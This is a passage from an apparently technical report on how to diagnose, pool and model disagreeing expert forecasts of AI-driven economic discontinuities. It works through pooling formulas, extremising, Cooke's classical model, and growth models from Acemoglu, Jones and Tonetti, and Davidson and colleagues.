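Real disputes can be harder to classify. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. They share his model but disagree with him about the facts that go into it. At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, people shared the facts but differed over the model. Some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

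The team can test the classification in a second round by giving a respondent the other side's factual claim and asking, "If this were true, what would your forecast be?" If the respondent's new forecast nearly matches the other side's, the disagreement came from that claim. If the forecast hardly changes, the disagreement came from something else, even if both people wrote about the claim at length.

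Karger and colleagues used a language model to list the factors that respondents mentioned, corrected the list by hand, and had a second model tag each mention so they could count them. On growth, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing the histories of electricity, cars and personal computers. Some economists also argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. These counts show which arguments are common, but a factor that everyone mentions may not explain why forecasts differ. Comparing how often people with high and low forecasts mention each factor is more useful.

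Murphy and colleagues had 1.7 million words of reasons to analyse, so they needed a summary. A smaller team can read everything. If 140 respondents write 200 words on each of five questions, one person can read the answers in about nine hours. Two people should classify the same sample independently before they use a language model to classify the rest. The reasons are also worth keeping until the questions resolve. Epoch AI reread respondents' reasons to investigate why the median forecast for Cybench had been so far off.

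### Finding an observation that would bring the camps together

More discussion is unlikely to settle a disagreement about models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The median expert spent 31 hours on the project, and the median superforecaster spent 80. Matthews, a journalist who covered it, noted that this much exposure to new information and opposing views did not change beliefs dramatically.

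A better approach is to look for a future observation that both camps agree would be informative. *Conditional Trees* reports interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters that produced 75 questions whose answers could inform estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their views. By these estimates, the interview questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

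The team can do the same for abrupt economic change. Suppose one camp gives it a 30% chance and the other 5%. The table shows how two possible observations would change their forecasts.

| | Chance of the observation | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model tops a benchmark: first camp | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| New model tops a benchmark: second camp | 80% | 5.5% | 3% |
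| Large firms halve the time to complete routine projects: first camp | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Large firms halve the time to complete routine projects: second camp | 10% | 32% | 2% |

All four rows are coherent. The benchmark is nearly useless for resolving the disagreement, because the camps would still be 25.5 points apart if a new model topped it. If projects speed up, the gap would shrink to 8 points. A speedup would also be evidence for which camp to trust, since the first camp thought it five times as likely as the second did. If projects don't speed up, the gap would shrink only to 18 points, so the team should look for a second observation that would persuade the first camp to lower its forecast.

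Measures of real work are good candidates for checking experts' answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research. For the economy, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends checking which forecasters' assumptions are holding up, starting with which jobs AI can automate.

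Both camps should approve the measure and its resolution criteria before any results are available, or the losing side can blame the data. The team should also record how much each person expects the result to change their forecast. If projects speed up and someone who said they would go from 5% to 32% stays at 5%, the reason they gave was probably not the real one, and the team should interview them again.

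## Combining the forecasts, and when not to

Once the team knows why its experts disagree, it has to decide whether to combine their answers into one number. *Pooling* combines them with a formula, but different formulas can give very different results. Suppose five experts put the chance of a discontinuity at 0.5%, 2%, 8%, 20% and 60%.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula is the mean, or *linear pool*:

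mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 90.5% / 5 = 18.1%.

The median is the middle answer, 8%. Another common choice uses odds. A probability *p* has odds of o = p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) ≈ 0.080,

which converts back to 0.080 / 1.080, or 7.4%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so researchers also call it *logarithmic pooling*.

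The formulas react differently when one expert changes an answer:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 18.1% | 8% | 7.4% |
| 0.5% becomes 0.01% | 18.0% | 8% | 3.5% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 24.1% | 8% | 10.3% |

The mean hardly moves when the lowest answer falls, because 0.5% is already close to zero. The geometric mean drops by more than half, because it responds to ratios and 0.01% is a fiftieth of 0.5%. This is a serious weakness in a survey about rare events. Few people can say whether they believe 0.5% or 0.01%, and the answer format alone can change such small probabilities by a much larger factor. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, so a team using the geometric mean should set a minimum, such as 0.1%, before it sees the answers.

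Averaging and the geometric mean also rest on different assumptions about how the experts are related. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Here, that means only one of the five experts has the right view of the economy, and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean assumes that the experts have weighed evidence about the same case, and it averages the strength of their evidence. The median requires no such assumption and is little affected by typing errors, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle.

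The choice of average also affects how the forecast changes with new evidence. Suppose the team learns something that is four times as likely if a discontinuity is coming as if it isn't, which multiplies the odds by four. The geometric mean rises from 7.4% to 24% whether the team updates each expert's answer and then pools, or pools first and then updates. The mean gives 34% if the team updates each expert first and 47% if it pools first. These two results differ because the news is also evidence for the views of the experts who thought a discontinuity likely, but updating each expert first still gives every expert equal weight.

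### Extremising

Forecasting tournaments often improve their pooled forecasts by *extremising* them, or pushing them away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor *γ* greater than 1. With *γ* = 2, the five experts' pooled forecast falls from 7.4% to 0.6%, barely above the lowest individual answer.

The reason for doing this is that experts may each have different evidence. Suppose two economists start from 50% and each see a separate indicator that points the right way 80% of the time. If both indicators point to a discontinuity, both economists say 80%. The probability that both indicators are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so someone who knew both would say 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. If both economists had seen the same indicator, the right answer would still be 80%.

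How much to extremise depends on how much information the experts share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from widely different sources need a lot of extremising, while those from a close team need little. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs almost none. In some cases the best adjustment is towards 50%, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising. Sending every expert the same briefing pack increases the information they share, which weakens the case for extremising.

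For an unprecedented event, even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Evidence should move a forecast away from the probability that the experts started with, which may be nowhere near 50%. If the five experts had independent evidence and the same starting probability *π*, the correct pooled odds would be

o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅ × ((1 − π) / π)⁴.

The last factor removes four of the five copies of the starting odds, since each expert's answer already includes them.

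| Shared starting probability | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 300,000 |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 2% | 95% |

If discontinuities normally happen 2% of the time, an expert who says 20% has seen strong evidence for one, and extremising away from 50% would lower the combined forecast when it should rise. Real experts share too much evidence for any of these figures to be credible, but the range shows how much the result depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for the economic effects of AI. Tournament organisers can choose *γ* by testing it on hundreds of resolved questions, whereas a survey team has no resolved questions about such discontinuities.

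### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

The team can pool quantile forecasts in two ways. It can average the experts' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles separately, or it can average the probabilities they give to each possible outcome, which produces a *mixture* of their forecasts.

Suppose one economist expects productivity growth of 2% after a capability jump and another expects 6%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 4% with the same standard deviation. This implies a 95% chance of growth between 3% and 5%, though each economist gives that range only about a 2% chance. Averaging their probabilities instead produces a mixture with peaks at 2% and 6%, and about a 2% chance of growth between 3% and 5%.

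Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". Their data suggest that it also makes single best guesses less accurate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the mixture of their distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from using the median of an equally weighted mixture.

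Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues, however, recommended averaging quantiles in 2013 because a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting had proved a related result for yes-or-no events in 2010, that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated if the forecasts differ. The two economists with separate indicators are an example. Each is calibrated, but the event happens 94% of the time when both say 80%, and 6% of the time when both say 20%. Their average is too cautious because it doesn't account for the fact that they reached the same view independently.

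Averaging quantiles reduces this problem but may not remove it. In a three-forecaster example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pooled forecast has an average squared error of 2.83, and a calibrated forecast would have a variance of the same size. The variance averages about 4.2 for the mixture and 3.5 for the averaged quantiles, so both are too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a correction that reshapes the mixture with a flexible curve, but fitting the curve requires past forecasts and outcomes.

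The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because it assumes that the experts are calibrated. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, cites 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in which people's ranges were generally too narrow. A mixture widens them, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that it can be better calibrated than the overconfident forecasts in it. For the economists who expect 2% and 6%, the mixture also shows the disagreement better, because an official can see that there are two views and that neither economist expects 4%.

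### Cooke's classical model

All the methods so far can treat experts equally. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure.

The team asks test questions about quantities in the experts' field that the experts don't know but the team knows or will soon learn. For each, experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Early guidance suggested eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

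**Calibration score.** If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. Let *pₖ* be these expected shares, *sₖ* the actual shares and *M* the number of questions. The team calculates

2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability, which comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, is the score. With ten questions, an expert with one value below the range, eight inside it and one above can score 0.83. An expert with three below, four inside and three above scores about 0.002. Small differences mean little, and even 0.83 and 0.39 are not reliably different with ten questions.

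**Information score.** An expert could pass the calibration test with uselessly wide ranges, so this score rewards narrow ones. It compares the probability *fₖ* in each interval with *rₖ*, the interval's share of the whole plausible range:

Σ fₖ ln(fₖ / rₖ).

For a quantity between 0 and 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, and percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weights most because it varies far more between experts than the other score does. Even without a cut-off, an expert with a calibration score of 0.83 and another score of 0.55 would get over 99% of the weight against one with 0.002 and 1.1. The team then uses the weights to mix the experts' distributions for the questions it cares about.

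### Does weighting by performance work?

Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. Equal weighting therefore gives a lot of influence to people whose stated ranges are unreliable.

Cooke and colleagues tested performance weights on 49 later studies with 530 experts. The true answers to the main questions were rarely available, so they calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. When the researchers shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the large differences in skill disappeared, which suggests that they were not just luck.

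The 42 wins out of 49 are weaker evidence for performance weights than they seem, because success was measured by the product of calibration and information, which the method also uses to set weights. On calibration alone, performance weights did worse than equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke (2017) acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that critics have also found weaker results. In the first such test, by Robert Clemen, performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

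An official worried about abrupt change may not want narrower ranges if they are less well calibrated. These studies also don't show whether skill on test questions carries over to an unprecedented event.

### The ice-sheet study

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied the model to a problem like the official's. Computer models of ice sheets left out or poorly represented some processes that could cause sudden melting. The researchers brought 22 experts to workshops in Washington and near London in 2018 and gave them 16 test questions. The experts then forecast snowfall, melting and ice loss into the sea for Greenland and Antarctica under two paths of global warming, so disagreement about future temperatures did not affect the answers. In a survey on AI, having experts forecast the economy on the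 assumption that a capability jump has happened similarly keeps disagreement about the jump out of their answers.

Only eight experts reached the cut-off of 0.01 and received any weight. For 5°C of warming, their combined forecast of sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 had a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm. For 2°C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

The cut-off was partly a matter of judgment. Choosing it to maximise the combination's score would have left only two experts with any weight, so Bamber and colleagues set it lower to keep experts from both workshops. Weighting the whole panel equally would have made the ranges about twice as wide on average. A survey that uses the method should show the equally weighted result alongside the weighted one, so that the official can see how much the weights change the result.

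### Test questions for the effects of AI

Good test questions are close to the main question in both subject and format. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. An AI survey could use a similar approach for young workers' unemployment:

| Test question | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, three months after the survey closes | Same quantity as the main question | Probably an ordinary quarter |
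| Change in output per worker in a company's unpublished AI trial | Tests knowledge of AI at work | One company may be unusual |
| Share of US firms using AI in the next official survey | Tests knowledge of adoption | Adoption may not affect jobs |
| Peak youth unemployment in Finland after its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed | Tests forecasts of a sudden break | Cause unrelated to AI; some experts may know the answer |

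Hanea and Nane would prefer forecasts about the same subject and treat past facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. But for abrupt change, questions like the Finnish one may be the only way to tell whether an expert's ranges allow for breaks. A test made up of ordinary quarters would favour people who never expect a break, as accuracy scores from quiet years do. At least a third of the questions should therefore come from past shocks. None should come from the briefing pack, since everyone will have read the answers.

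The classical model suits only one of the five model questions, on unemployment among young workers, because only that question asks for quantiles. It uses the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so the expected shares of true values in the four ranges become 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A version for yes-or-no events exists but needs many more test questions. The team shouldn't apply weights from the unemployment question to questions about emergency orders, which require different expertise.

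### Combining by discussion

Experts can also combine their views by talking. In the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating the group. In the *IDEA protocol*, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts answer privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and answer privately again. The team averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

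Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. But many of the tasks were far simpler than forecasting abrupt economic change. More recently, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical support for almost any of the choices that guidelines recommend, so the team has little reason to expect a large gain from one protocol over another.

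Discussion can also produce false consensus. After seeing each other's answers, the five experts might move to 5%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 15%. If the expert who said 60% had misread the question, the narrower spread is an improvement. But if that expert got tired of defending an unpopular view, the official will see agreement that doesn't exist. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. The criticism is fair when the rounds continue until answers converge, but less so when the number of rounds is fixed and the team reports the remaining spread.

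Extreme outcomes are especially at risk of being neglected. *Iceman Cometh*, Resources' account of the ice-sheet study, argues that people who have to agree on a range will concentrate on likely outcomes, because unlikely ones are harder to agree on. An abrupt economic change is one of those unlikely outcomes.

Discussion doesn't always have this effect. In the ice-sheet workshops, the experts saw provisional results on the second day and could revise their answers, but few did. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays, found that experts can become more consistent without becoming more certain. The safest course is to use discussion to clear up misreadings and exchange evidence, keep the private first answers, and ask anyone who changes their answer a lot to write down why.

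### The case against combining

Some specialists would not pool the forecasts at all. Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that combining them is rarely appropriate for problems such as climate change, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Suppose that the three lowest of the five experts think firms need decades to reorganise around AI, and the two highest think AI agents will take over whole jobs without any reorganisation. The first group's forecasts average 3.5% and the second group's average 40%. The overall mean of 18.1% therefore depends on how many people the team invited from each group, as in Nordhaus's climate survey.

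Morgan also prefers to display the range of judgments. Morgan warns that when experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view and should not serve as input to a non-linear model. In an invented example of this problem, each economist forecasts how many workers AI will displace and how many of them will quickly find new jobs.

| | Displaced | Quickly re-employed | Left without work |
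|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 4 million | 90% | 0.4 million |
| Second economist | 1 million | 50% | 0.5 million |
| Average of each input | 2.5 million | 70% | 0.75 million |

The economists nearly agree about the number left without work, but a model that uses the averaged inputs gives a figure at least 50% higher than either economist's. Mixing the inputs separately is no better. It assigns a one-in-four chance to 4 million workers being displaced and only half of them finding jobs, which would leave 2 million without work. Neither economist expects that combination, and the first expects high re-employment because rapid adoption will create new jobs. Running the model once for each economist and combining only the results avoids this problem.

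Morgan also raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone has expertise in predicting outcomes that depend on individual and social behaviour. This applies especially to the policy questions. A former regulator may understand exactly how an emergency order works but be unable to predict whether a president will sign one.

The usual reply is that any decision based on the forecasts implies some weighting of them. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a discontinuity happened. An official who cares only about expected costs should set it up if the probability of a discontinuity is above 10%. The mean of the five forecasts is above 10%, but the median and the geometric mean of the odds are not. If the team refuses to combine the forecasts, the official still has to choose, and may just follow the expert they heard from most recently.

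Practical work often needs a single distribution too. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* points out that a larger model may have so many other uncertain inputs that running it separately for each expert becomes unmanageable.

This reply is right that the official can't avoid a judgment, but it doesn't follow that the team has to supply a precise probability. Let *w* be the chance that the second camp has the right model. The programme is worthwhile if

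3.5% × (1 − w) + 40% × w > 10%,

which means that *w* must be above about 18%. The official then has to judge only whether the second camp's model is at least that plausible, and can ask for the evidence on that point. The team can also keep the whole range as an imprecise probability instead of choosing a value for *w*.

### A rule for choosing

The choice of method should depend on why the answers differ:

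| Reason for the difference | What to report |
|---|---|
| Same model and evidence, but small errors of judgment | Median probability; averaged quantiles for quantities |
| Same model, but separate evidence | Geometric mean of odds, extremised only if similar questions have resolved |
| Unequal skill, shown by at least 15 relevant test questions | Cooke's weighted mixture, next to an equally weighted one |
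| Different causal models | A separate forecast for each model, and the weight at which the decision would change |
| Unknown | All the answers, with the mean or an equally weighted mixture if someone must have one forecast |

Among the model questions, the one about a capability jump is the best to pool, because respondents are extending the same published index. The question about productivity after a jump probably belongs in the fourth row. The team should write down its rule before the answers arrive, because when forecasts are as far apart as 0.5% and 60%, someone who has seen them could pick a formula to get 7% or 18%.

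## Building a model from forecasts that conflict

When experts hold different causal models, the team can build a separate small model from each expert's answers and compare the results. A spreadsheet is enough to start. The simplest useful version covers only when a jump arrives and how large it is.

### A model with one jump

The economy grows at a baseline rate, say 2.5% a year, until a discontinuity arrives. Growth then moves to a new level and stays there. Arrivals follow a constant yearly rate, λ, so the probability that the jump arrives within *T* years is

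P = 1 − e^(−λT), which rearranges to λ = −ln(1 − P) / T.

| Chance within five years | λ | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.017 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.045 | 4.4% | 36% |

With a constant rate, the jump never becomes more likely as AI models improve, which few experts would accept. The team can test whether an expert's forecasts fit a constant rate by also asking for a ten-year probability. If the rate is constant, an expert who gives 8% for five years should give about 15% for ten. If the expert gives 30% instead, λ must rise from 0.017 per year in the first five years to 0.055 in the next five, and the team should use both rates.

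Now suppose there is a 5% chance that growth will have jumped to 10% by a certain year. The mean forecast for that year is

0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 2.9%.

If growth normally varies around its level with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the possible jump raises the median only from 2.5% to 2.6%, but it raises the 90th percentile from 4.4% to 4.9%. A central forecast can therefore show little sign of the event the official asked about, so the model's main output should be the probability that growth will pass a threshold, as in the answer to Question 2.

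The spreadsheet's output also has to match the wording of the survey question. The 6% threshold in Question 2 applies to average productivity growth over two years, so the spreadsheet should calculate that average. If growth jumps from 2% to 6% halfway through the two years, the average is only 4%, which misses the threshold.

### From capability to policy

The next version makes the economic jump depend on a capability jump, and the policy response depend on both. These two camps are invented:

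| | Cautious camp | Bold camp | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Economic jump, given a capability jump | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Abrupt policy change, given both jumps | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| All three | 1.0% | 19.2% | 20 |

The camps disagree about every link, but the second, which concerns the economy, produces most of the gap. The cautious camp's answer would rise from 1.0% to 1.4% if it adopted only the bold camp's view of capabilities, to 1.3% if it adopted only the bold view of policy, and to 9.6% if it adopted only the bold view of the economy. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed mostly about the economic link, so a team with little time should question people about it first.

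Policy can also change after a capability jump alone, as it did in 2026. Suppose both camps put the chance of a policy change after such a jump at 30%. The cautious camp's total probability of an abrupt policy change is then 0.4 × 0.96 × 30% + 1.0%, or about 12%, and the bold camp's is 30%. Their estimates differed by a factor of 20 for the full chain but differ by a factor of only about 2.4 for policy. An official mainly concerned with whether to expect emergency controls therefore faces much less disagreement than one who asks about growth.

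As with the displaced workers in the previous section, averaging the inputs first can mislead. Recall the economist who gave a capability jump a 40% chance and an economic jump a 5% chance after it, and the AI researcher who said 4% and 50%. Both arrive at 2%. Their average probabilities are 22% and 27.5%, which multiply to 6%, three times what either of them thinks. In general, for two links *a* and *b*,

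average of (a × b) = average a × average b + Cov(a, b),

where Cov is the covariance between the two answers across experts. Here it is negative, because the person who is confident about one link doubts the other. With the cautious and bold camps it is positive, and multiplying the averages gives 7.7% for the full chain instead of 10.1%.

The events themselves can be linked too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop would be enough by itself to keep AI progress accelerating at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these were independent, the chance that at least one was enough would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 96.5%. If the same unknown facts decided all three, it could be as low as 80%. Conditional questions avoid this problem in the chain because each answer already takes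 the earlier events into account.

### What growth would jump to

The model still needs a level for growth after the jump. Economists have published three kinds of estimate, and they differ enormously.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them:

productivity gain = 20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

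The first two figures multiply to the 4.6% of tasks discussed earlier. The third is based on the 27% cut in labour costs that AI produced in experiments, reduced to allow for costs other than labour. The result is slightly below the 0.71% in an earlier version. Acemoglu then lowers the result to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

An increase of 0.06 percentage points a year is not a jump. But the estimate leaves out any effect of AI on the process of science, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to be large within ten years. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this sets aside the most important channel in a single sentence. That criticism is fair if the figure is used as a forecast for all AI, but less so if it is used as an estimate for the kind of AI that existed in 2024. In June 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains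 would need "something close to AGI", which is roughly the condition in the official's question.

In *weak-link* models, every task is essential and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the outputs *Yᵢ* of all tasks with the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines did tasks worth a share *s* of GDP with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

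(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2%. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the gain depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (the value Jones and Tonetti use) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite |

The paper prints 18% for the first row, but the formula gives 19%. "Nothing else changed" is a strong condition because it assumes the people and machines no longer needed for cognitive work add no output elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining tasks without losing productivity, output of those tasks would rise by half, and the 19% would become 78%.

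Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. These figures come from the March 2026 version, and Jones and Tonetti caution that they may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) quotes 13% by 2040 for the fastest scenario, apparently from a later version, and argues for at least 30%.

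Whether growth eventually explodes in the baseline version of this model depends on roughly

Φ = (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g,

where *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks, *x* is the rate of automation and *g* is current growth, all per year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With *h* at 0.5%, *g* at 3% and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 for US business (*x* = 1.7%) and about 2 for computers (*x* = 4%). Even in the second case the explosion takes decades, since it has to wait for the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward while they delay the benefits, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can be very costly. This is another reason to let policy change without an economic jump.

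The third kind of model starts from automated research. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let *A* be its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. With computing power fixed, the standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + a − b.

Here *a* is the percentage by which 1% more research effort speeds up progress, and *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *a* is larger than *b*, then *r* is above 1 and *A* approaches infinity at a finite date, called a *singularity*. The time until that date is 1 / ((r − 1) × initial growth rate). If efficiency initially doubles every year (a growth rate of about 0.7), the singularity comes after about 7 years when *r* is 1.2 and about 29 years when *r* is 1.05. There is no singularity when *r* is 1.

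*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. Progress in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

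Other researchers question how much automated research could do by itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically on its own, but that automating research might not. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. If they can't, *a* in the equation above would fall as the number of AI researchers grew, which could delay the explosion.

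| Model | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 points a year of extra productivity growth | AI takes over about 5% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, business pace | 2.5% growth in 2075 | Slow tasks hold back the rest |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Nearly 10% growth in 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity within six years | AI automates all software research |

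Specialists explain these differences in two ways. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to weak links. The first explanation fits Acemoglu but doesn't account for the disagreement between the other two groups, since both consider very capable AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti emphasise how poorly tasks substitute for each other, while in Davidson and colleagues' model bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

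The team can find out where each expert stands on this without mentioning σ. It could ask, "If AI did a third of today's work at no cost, and everyone else's output stayed the same, by how much would GDP rise?" An answer of 19% corresponds to a σ of 0.3, and 50% to 0.5. The team can also ask how long AI would take to automate half of the remaining tasks.

The results then go into the jump model with two adjustments. Growth rises gradually in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the spreadsheet should use a path of growth rates instead of a single new level. For a singularity, the team must cap growth, because otherwise even a 0.1% chance of infinite growth makes the mean infinite. The probability that growth passes 6% doesn't depend on the cap, as long as the cap is above 6%.

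### One expert at a time

Each expert's answers belong together. Someone who expects an enormous jump often has a particular kind of AI in mind, and so gives it a lower probability than a colleague who would count a modest one. In this invented example, the baseline is again 2.5%:

| | Chance of a jump in five years | Growth after a jump | Mean growth in year five | Chance of a jump to over 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
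| First expert | 40% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Second expert | 8% | 10% | 3.1% | 8% |
| Third expert | 2% | 30% | 3.1% | 2% |
| Model run on average answers | 17% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 17% |

All three experts expect mean growth of about 3%, but running the model on their averaged answers gives 4.5%. It also gives a 17% chance of a jump to over 6%, twice as high as any expert's. Running the model separately for each expert and then averaging the results gives mean growth of 3%.

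The same mistake gets worse over longer periods. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance of a jump within five years and another gives 60%. If each expert's rate stays constant, the chances over 20 years are 8% and 97%, which average 53%. If the team first averages the five-year answers to 31% and then runs the model, it gets 77%.

To include the experts' uncertainty about size, the team can draw several thousand outcomes for each person. Each draw picks an arrival date using that person's λ, then a growth path from that person's distribution. An economist who accepts weak links should get a weak-link path, while an undecided economist can give each growth model a weight. The team should keep each person's draws separate so that it can distinguish an expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between confident experts.

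The report to the official should have one line for each expert, sorted by the probability of passing the threshold and marked with the growth model used. A summary can give the lowest, median and highest results, and the number of experts above the probability that matters for the decision. "Nine of the 40 economists put the chance above 10%, and eight of the nine doubt that weak links matter much" is more useful than an average, and the official can also see from it which argument to look into.

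### Carrying a range through the model

An expert who can't justify a single number can give an *imprecise probability*, which is a range or set of probabilities. The lower end is the most the expert would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the least they would sell one for. With a range of 10% to 50%, they would buy the ticket for up to 10 cents, sell it for at least 50 cents, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

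With a range of probabilities, uncertainty about which probability is right can affect a decision. It has no effect if someone instead spreads their belief evenly from 10% to 50% and cares only about expected winnings, because they should then bet as if the probability were 30%.

The team carries ranges through the chain by multiplying the lowest defensible values together, and then the highest. If the chance of a capability jump is between 20% and 50%, and the chance of an economic jump after it is between 2% and 40%, the chance of both is between 0.4% and 20%. A value is defensible if someone can give a reason for it that holds up under questioning. Using the most extreme answers received would be a mistake, because the range would then widen as more people were invited.

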